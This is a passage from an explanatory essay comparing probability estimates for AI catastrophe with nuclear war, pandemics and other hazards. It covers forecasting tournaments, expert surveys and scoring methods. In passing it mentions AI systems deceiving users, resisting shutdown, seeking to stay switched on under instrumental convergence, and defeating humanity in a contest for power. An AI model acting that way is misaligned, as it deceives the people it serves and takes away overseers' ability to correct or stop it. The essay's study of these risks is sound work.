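NASA's managers did much worse. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost, or about one in 68. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would be about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39% at the engineers' rate. The managers didn't base their number on a detailed fault tree, so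 their failure is evidence against unsupported confidence more than against the method.

### AI models without accident data

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares *Challenger* with AI and points out that the shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either. People often have to decide using rough expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. But the engineers had 24 earlier flights to learn from, and on several of them hot gas had damaged the rubber seals whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. Rasmussen's team had failure rates for pumps and valves, and later accidents helped engineers improve their models.

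Some evidence of this kind is available for models of AI catastrophe. Testers can measure how often an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down. These results are relevant to Carlsmith's fourth premise, as burst tyres were to Concorde's safety, and a high rate would be a warning even if no serious harm had followed. The fifth premise is much harder to test, since no experiment can show how often a contest for power between AI systems and humanity would end in human defeat. As with the last two steps of Hellman's chain, the probability has to be estimated by judgement, and accidents will not correct the estimate in time to be useful.

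These estimates do not settle whether AI ranks above nuclear war. Hellman's four steps give a 1% to 22% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, and Carlsmith's two estimates for an AI catastrophe in that period, 5% and later over 10%, fall within that range. The outcomes also differ, because a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, while Carlsmith's figures are for a permanent loss.

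## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Hellman and Carlsmith had to rely on judgement for the last steps of their chains. Other researchers ask people directly for the probability of the whole disaster, ideally for several hazards at once so that they can rank them. This method, called elicitation, can be used for any hazard, even one with no record of harm. But the answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is asked.

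### Ord's table

The best-known comparison is by one person, Toby Ord, who estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put the chance at 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI whose aims conflict with humanity's), 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. His total for all hazards, including unforeseen ones, was 1 in 6.

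Ord wrote that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If he had overestimated the risk from AI threefold and underestimated the risk from nuclear war threefold, AI would still be 11 times as dangerous. But errors of that size could put engineered pandemics ahead of AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* argues that a factor of three is surprisingly narrow, and that even the order of magnitude may remain uncertain after years of research. It also asks what "unaligned AI" covers. Ord concentrates on AI systems that seize control, so it is unclear whether his 1 in 10 includes a dictator's misuse of obedient AI or a slow handover of power to machines.

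Ord explains in *The Precipice Revisited* that the nuclear figure is low partly because scientists know of no way an all-out war with current arsenals would cause extinction. Nearly four years after the book, he thought the nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a probable new arms race. He thought the climate risk had fallen because emissions were heading well below the worst scenario and climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming from doubled carbon dioxide, which was 1.5–4.5°C, to 2.5–4°C.

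Ord thought the risk from AI had fallen in some ways and risen in others. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, and they are not inherently agents that pursue goals, but the companies building them were competing harder. Companies have since built many agents from these models, so the point about agents is less reassuring today.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, 89 were superforecasters, chosen for their strong forecasting record on short-range questions, and 80 were experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next they debated in mixed teams,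 and finally they read another team's arguments. They revised their forecasts throughout.

Forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, but forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon enough to award prizes, and nobody could receive one after human extinction. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which the institute used for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who came closest scored best. The idea is that people who can predict the other side's answers probably understand its arguments. But the method rewards accurate predictions of the group's opinion even if the group is wrong. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued reasons.

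Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, compares the median forecasts with Ord's. The tournament figures below are for 2100 and come from superforecasters, except in the AI experts row. The tournament used the 10% threshold for a catastrophe and counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
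| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | – |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures suggests that they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear ones. The calculation is rough because the median answers to two questions can come from different people.

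The ranking also depends on the forecast's end date. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030 at 0.5% and of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%. They also ranked nuclear weapons first for extinction risk over that period.

The superforecasters disagreed with Ord most sharply about engineered pathogens. He considered them 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, whereas the superforecasters considered nuclear war seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord's definition of disaster is wider and includes a collapse without recovery, but nuclear war could cause that too. The superforecasters' figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that discussing the question openly could spread dangerous information.

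Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, with a median probability of 6% for extinction from any cause, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A reader's comment on that announcement gives the experts' figure for extinction by nuclear weapons as 0.55%. The experts' figures for both AI and nuclear weapons are therefore seven or eight times the superforecasters', and both groups consider extinction by AI about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons. The institute also found that people who gave high figures for one hazard tended to do so for the others. A group's ranking may therefore be more reliable than its absolute numbers, which partly reflect how pessimistic its members are generally.

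The superforecasters and experts disagreed partly about whether very capable AI would arrive soon enough to matter. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or change the economy just as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what such systems would do.

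The written arguments made similar points. Doubters argued that people in very remote places would be hard to kill, and that AI would have little incentive to make the effort. Those who were more worried replied that AI might use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has invented yet, and would need to succeed only once.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, did not materially change either group's views. They also found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on short-range questions. Those results therefore give little reason to prefer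 one group's long-range figures.

Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, seem to favour the lower estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the top and bottom fifths of superforecasters by this score. The top fifth put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4% and the bottom fifth at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The people who understood their opponents best may have been right to worry less, but people often assume that others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high estimate would tend to score badly even if the estimate were correct. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

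The participants' priorities also differed from their probabilities. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only after the tournament, when they answered a question about $50 billion and had to assume that nobody was yet spending anything on any of the hazards. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded compared with nuclear risk.

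### The expert panel of 2026

The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, so its AI forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, or LEAP. Its ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

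| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | About 30% | 67% |

The median expert considers AI more dangerous than all other hazards combined in the rapid scenario, but less dangerous in the slow one. The institute calculated AI's share for each person and then took the median. This removes the effect of general pessimism, since doubling every estimate leaves AI's share unchanged.

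The experts disagreed about what to count as an AI catastrophe. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the remaining hazards as substantial on their own. This is the problem of shared causes again. When the question is only whether AI "directly caused" a disaster, each expert has to decide individually how to count disasters with several causes.

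A single estimate for AI requires a probability for each scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the moderate scenario carried a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2100, the overall risk would be

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 5% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 5.3%.

Those weights date from 2025 and probably put too little on rapid progress. That year, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. AI agents at OpenAI solved one in September 2026. Doubling the weight on rapid progress, and shrinking the other two in proportion, raises the overall risk to 6.7%.

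*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s ...* (2025), a forum post, argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to human-level AI. Panel members choose whichever scenario fits best, so the slow one also has to cover a world in which progress stalls, and the 2% may be too high for that world.

LEAP also covered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. They most often expected it to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

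### Surveys that cover only AI

Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts, who compared 24 AI risks only with one another, so their answers cannot show whether AI is more dangerous than war or disease. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their own expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

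The highest average estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power. These cannot be added together, because the risks overlap. The format may also have raised the figures. Someone with no idea how bad the harm would be might spread the points evenly, which puts 20% on catastrophe. The averages differ between risks, so not every answer was like this, but a few such answers would raise every estimate.

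An older figure, 5%, still appears in many arguments about AI. It comes from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which questioned 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no deadline, and it combined extinction with disempowerment, which a ranking should separate. It also asked only about AI, so it does not show how the same people would have rated nuclear war.

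Kestin and Soares (2026) reused the question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adding the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. In March 2026, they asked people attending a Harvard talk by Soares, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from 50% to 70%. Their median before the talk was already ten times that of the AI researchers, which shows how much the choice of audience matters.

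Kauk (2026) surveyed 241 AI models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models' agreement is not independent evidence, because they learned from overlapping collections of text that probably included the published surveys. Polls, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of their explanations.

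### Percentages, odds and answer options

The form of a question had its largest effect in a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament. The median answer of 912 college graduates was a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million, as titotal reports, which makes the first estimate 750,000 times the second. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

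titotal's explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers a question brings to mind. People mostly meet percentages between 1 and 99, while they meet long odds in lotteries. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects.

It also doesn't show that the lower answer is better. A typical mammal species has roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in the period covered, so an estimate of 1 in 15 million implies that humanity is over 1,000 times as safe as that, even with nuclear weapons and AI included. That estimate is almost certainly too low, although 5% may be far too high.

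Experts may be less easily swayed. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on the tournament's announcement, expected a smaller effect among experts because most had already formed considered views, and among superforecasters because they are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. A thousandfold effect would reduce the AI experts' 3% to 1 in 33,000.

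People can also overstate small risks to avoid seeming overconfident. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his cautious answer is about 700 times too high.

Fixed answer options can also force people to overstate small risks. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 survey whose lowest answer was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Anyone who believed the risk was 1 in 10,000 had to overstate it a hundredfold. Kestin and Soares offered their Harvard audience seven ranges, five of which lay above 20%.

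*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers misread odds, taking 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. For chances below 1%, it recommends frequencies with the same denominator, such as 14 and 20 in 10,000.

### Medians and means

How researchers summarise the answers can matter as much as the question. In Spencer Greenberg's 2017 surveys, also described in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, the median estimates for human extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, while the means ranged from 11% to 18%. Between 11% and 18% of people gave a chance of at least 50%, and their answers account for most of the mean.

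The choice between median and mean can reverse a ranking. Suppose five experts put the risk from one hazard at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 20% and 30%, and all five put the risk from another at 1%. The second hazard ranks higher by the median (1% against 0.1%), but the first ranks higher by the mean (about 10% against 1%). The choice matters for AI because experts' estimates vary so widely. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, and titotal shows a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

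Careless answers and misread questions distort a median less than a mean. A mean is more useful to someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because a two in five chance that the risk is at least 20% is serious even if most experts put it lower. Neither shows how uncertain each expert is. Karger and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between experts.

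### Who answers, and what they think they are answering

People who consider a hazard grave are more likely to study it and to accept an invitation to discuss it. About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, and 20% of the people invited took part. The bias could also lower the estimates if AI researchers underestimate the dangers of the field they chose as a career.

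The general public is not a neutral standard either. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that Americans' most common estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but their median estimate was about 15%. That median is about seven times the 2% that the college graduates gave.

The same people can appear calm or alarmed depending on the outcome they judge. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance to an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and 2% to 10% to one that kills a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues paired the same sum with 1 million deaths, which should make their outcome less likely. Yet LEAP's answers imply a chance of about 16% for the smaller event by 2031 (62% × 25%), while Saeri's experts gave 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri's experts may have been more worried, or thinking of harms that LEAP's threshold left out, such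 as authoritarian lock-in.

### A protocol for comparing hazards

These problems suggest some rules for anyone who wants to rank AI against other hazards by asking people:

1. Define each outcome in the same words for every hazard, with separate questions for extinction, disempowerment and disasters with shared causes.
2. Ask the same people about every hazard. Recruit from several fields as well as from forecasters, pay enough to attract people with no prior interest in the subject, and publish how many declined or dropped out.
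3. Give everyone the same short summary of each hazard's record and base rates, then collect a first answer before any discussion.
4. Let people type any number. Ask half of them for a percentage and half for a frequency out of 10 million, with example events that run from a coin toss to a lightning strike. If the two halves differ greatly, report both results.
5. For AI, ask for the risk in each scenario for capabilities and safeguards, and for the probability of that scenario.
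6. When someone gives a tiny probability, ask how likely the argument behind it is to be wrong, for the reason that Ord and colleagues give.
7. Let people exchange reasons and revise their answers, but keep the first answers too, so that readers can see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.
8. Publish every answer without names, along with the median and the mean. Work out the ratio between hazards for each person before averaging.
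9. Include questions about the same hazards that will have answers within a year or two, and score them.

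## Checking how far experts and forecasters have been right

The 2022 tournament asked about the near future as well as the year 2100, so some of its participants' forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the 172 questions. These 38 all had answers by mid-2025 and dealt with AI, clean energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

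### What the tournament's participants got right and wrong

Superforecasters and domain experts both expected slower progress in AI than occurred. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that came about on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
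| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four probabilities in each column makes these results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. This treats the four results as independent, but all four reflect the rapid improvement of language models. If they count as a single observation, the experts' advantage is closer to three to one. That advantage is also only in judging how fast AI improves. Even when both groups assumed that very powerful AI would arrive, the experts still gave a much higher chance of extinction.

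Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would have a similar record.

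Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the groups. The best and worst groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the participants had some skill. Yet the typical participant failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of all forecasts by participants improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

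This success is little evidence that such formulas would work for extinction, because the no-change formula would give extinction a probability of zero and still score perfectly in every year before an extinction.

The institute also compared each person's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk and found correlations close to zero. Participants who were more worried were therefore about as accurate as those who were less worried, although a modest link could easily go undetected with only 38 questions. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

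### How far AI has passed those questions

In 14 months, AI went from Olympiad problems, which gifted teenagers are meant to solve in an afternoon, to a Millennium Prize problem, which mathematicians can work on for a whole career. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, on 1 September 2026 and announced a solution a week later. OpenAI reports that its agents also settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. The controversy is over whether unpublished work by outside mathematicians deserves some of the credit.

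In *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, and 20% by 2030. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% by 2030. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), on the public forecasting site Metaculus, uses a stricter version, in which AI must work independently and a journal must publish the proof. The median forecast from 17 people was December 2035.

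The LEAP forecasts may nevertheless score well for 2027. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. Its rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so a solution from September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the rule and gave 2% for 2027, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He will outscore the median expert, but so will anyone who gave 2% because they thought AI was bad at mathematics. Even the 2030 deadline may be too early, because the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the one Millennium problem solved before, took seven years to be awarded.

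The institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP yet, but early evidence again suggests that the forecasts are too low. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. By 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

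People who worry about AI have done somewhat better on near-term capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the best model's score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high for a programming test (88%, against an actual 81%).

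The same people were less accurate about AI's effects. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave OpenAI a 30% chance of raising its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Those who expected machines to match human workers by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. These forecasts looked only a year ahead, so they were easier than the tournament's.

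### Why skill at rare events is hard to measure

Even a long record might not reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor show this with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event. G knows it too, but never gives a figure below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters receive a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

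F and G give different answers for only one event in 100. If G's lowest figure is ε, they differ on a share ε of events, and on each of those G's expected loss is itself of order ε, so F's average lead per event is of order ε². Luck affects the scores much more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, which gives the average of N scores a standard error of √(0.1/N). F's lead shows only when this error is well below ε², so

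N must be of order 1/ε⁴.

For ε = 0.01, that is 100 million forecasts. The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, penalises G even less, so N rises to the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

The figure of 100 million questions assumes that F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000. Only about 1,000 of those questions have true probabilities below 1%, so a tournament made up entirely of rare events could distinguish F from G with about 1,000 questions. Large exaggerations are even easier to detect. If G gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If G's forecasts were right, the chance of that would be only 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call systematic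 overestimation of rare events undetectable.

For AI catastrophe, however, their conclusion largely holds. Nobody has 300 independent questions that resemble it, and the tournament has scored 38 questions of all kinds. Distinguishing a one-in-10,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk would take about 30,000 independent questions. Skill at forecasting rare earthquakes or bankruptcies also might not carry over to AI.

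### Are the forecasts inflated?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of AI risk are probably too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and a technology that powerful might change it for the worse. Among people who work on AI safety, they argue, giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, where concern about AI is common. A few elections would expose a forecaster who always favoured incumbents, but there are no outcomes to reveal a bias in forecasts of extinction, and averaging those forecasts does not remove a bias they share.

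Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rule inflates risk forecasts. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to aim high. If a forecaster is 90% confident that a risk is one in a million but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is really 10%, the score rewards a forecast of 1%, the weighted mean. The median is one in a million, and they suggest that it may be closer to what we mean by a true belief. But someone with those views does think the event has a 1% chance of happening, and 1% is the right figure for calculating expected deaths, so the scoring rule does not inflate the forecast in this case.

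Forecasters could also be underestimating the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a footnote, but they find the reasons less persuasive and set them aside because they think those who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. Who bears the burden of proof has no bearing on whether the estimates are too high or too low. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what AI would be able to do, and most of the errors that anyone has been able to check are of this kind. This does not prove that they underestimate the danger too, because more capable AI might also be easier to control. Narayanan and Kapoor also advise anyone who uses such estimates to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because past research found that domain experts forecast worse. The tournament's follow-up, published after their essay, found no such difference.

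People who decline to put a number on the risk still judge its size when they decide whether to act on it. For example, a safety measure might remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people, but use money that could otherwise save 10,000 lives. Counting only people now alive, the measure is worthwhile if the risk is above one in 80,000. A government that rejects the measure because the danger is too remote has implicitly judged the risk to be lower than that.

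Governments can have other grounds for refusing a measure, such as doubt that it would work. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader of their essay replied that the policies should then also do good if the risk is high. Some policies may do both, but a limit on AI development might be essential if the risk is 10% and wasteful if it is one in a million, so someone would have to decide which estimate is more plausible.

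### Knowledge, selection and pessimism

If people worry about AI because they know more about it, their estimates deserve extra weight. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

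The link between knowledge and worry is weak. The correlation for instrumental convergence was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field's survey randomly assigned participants to read either one of three warnings about AI or other technologies or an ordinary news article. Opinions barely changed after any of them, though a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for years of study. About 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers among them came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. The most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning than the others, so both groups had gaps in their knowledge.

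Estimates for hazards unrelated to AI give better evidence of a general disposition. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) examines the chance that the tournament's participants gave to a natural event, such as an asteroid impact or giant eruption, killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third of participants most concerned about AI put it at 0.14% and the least concerned third at 0.01%, a 14-fold difference that knowledge of AI can hardly explain.

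Clancy concludes that the experts are probably too pessimistic, because pessimists have a reason to become experts on catastrophe, whereas excessive optimism doesn't help anyone win forecasting tournaments, and the regular feedback superforecasters get would expose it. This is plausible, but the feedback comes from everyday questions, and on AI progress it has lately shown the superforecasters to be too cautious. The pattern could also reflect a real disagreement about how fragile societies are. The death toll from a giant eruption, for example, depends on whether governments can keep distributing food, and someone who doubts that they can has reason to fear several hazards.

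Few other records compare experts with superforecasters on similar questions. Clancy cites a study of development projects in which academics' and superforecasters' best guesses were equally good, but superforecasters were better at judging the range of likely results. In another project, experts estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their midpoint estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and their upper estimates to 5.4. Apparently one attack happened. If attacks are independent, the chance of one or none is 24% at the midpoint rate and 3% at the upper rate, so the record is evidence against only the upper estimates.

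### Scoring people on one another's forecasts

The tournament's long-range questions used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might produce honest answers because forecasters who cannot confer need an answer to converge on, and the most accurate one is the natural choice if each expects the others to aim for accuracy.

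In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

Reciprocal scoring works if effort brings people closer to the truth and if they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either condition holds for AI catastrophe. More effort may not help when there is so little evidence, and the tournament's published medians now give everyone an obvious number to copy. Future estimates could therefore converge without becoming more accurate. The method also does not reward private knowledge. A participant who has good evidence that the risk is 3%, but knows that the others have not seen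 it and will say 0.4%, scores best by predicting 0.4%.

Asking people to predict a panel's verdict can also obscure what they believe. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that the institute first reported LEAP's 23% figure as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress, when the question asked what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. Suppose an expert expects 90% of the panel to choose it if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should then answer 36%, and one who answers 23% must give it a chance of only about 4%. At least one superforecaster admitted to mistakenly giving the probability of rapid progress instead, so nobody knows how to interpret the average.

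The institute corrected its wording but defended the question. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute will be able to score forecasts against the panel's vote. titotal recommends asking for both the belief and the prediction.

### Weighting sources when records do not settle the matter

A forecasting record should count only for questions like those it covers. The experts' better record on AI tests is a reason to lean towards them on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but not on whether such AI would kill people, so an estimate should weight forecasters separately on the two questions. The same applies to forecasts by AI systems. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on short-range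 questions. That is almost no reason to give more weight to an AI model's estimate of extinction risk.

Where no relevant track record exists, roughly equal weights are a sensible start, and the exact weights matter less than including both groups. For extinction from AI, the superforecasters' estimate was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%, which gives 1.7% with equal weights. Three-to-one weights give 1.0% if they favour the superforecasters and 2.3% if they favour the experts, a difference of little more than twofold. Using only one group's estimate matters more, because the two differ about eightfold. Any average should appear next to the separate figures, because when the groups disagree this much it doesn't represent either group's view.

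AI forecasts made before ChatGPT deserve less weight than newer ones. No existing forecasting record can justify trusting a forecaster who puts a risk at one in 10,000 over one who puts it at one in a million.

It also helps to decide in advance how new results will change the weights. If Bostrom affirms by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, the experts will have given that outcome nine times the probability the superforecasters did (9% against 1%). Someone who had weighted the two groups equally on the speed of AI progress should then give the experts about 90% of the weight on that question, but keep the same weights on how deadly AI would be.

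## How published rankings place AI among other threats

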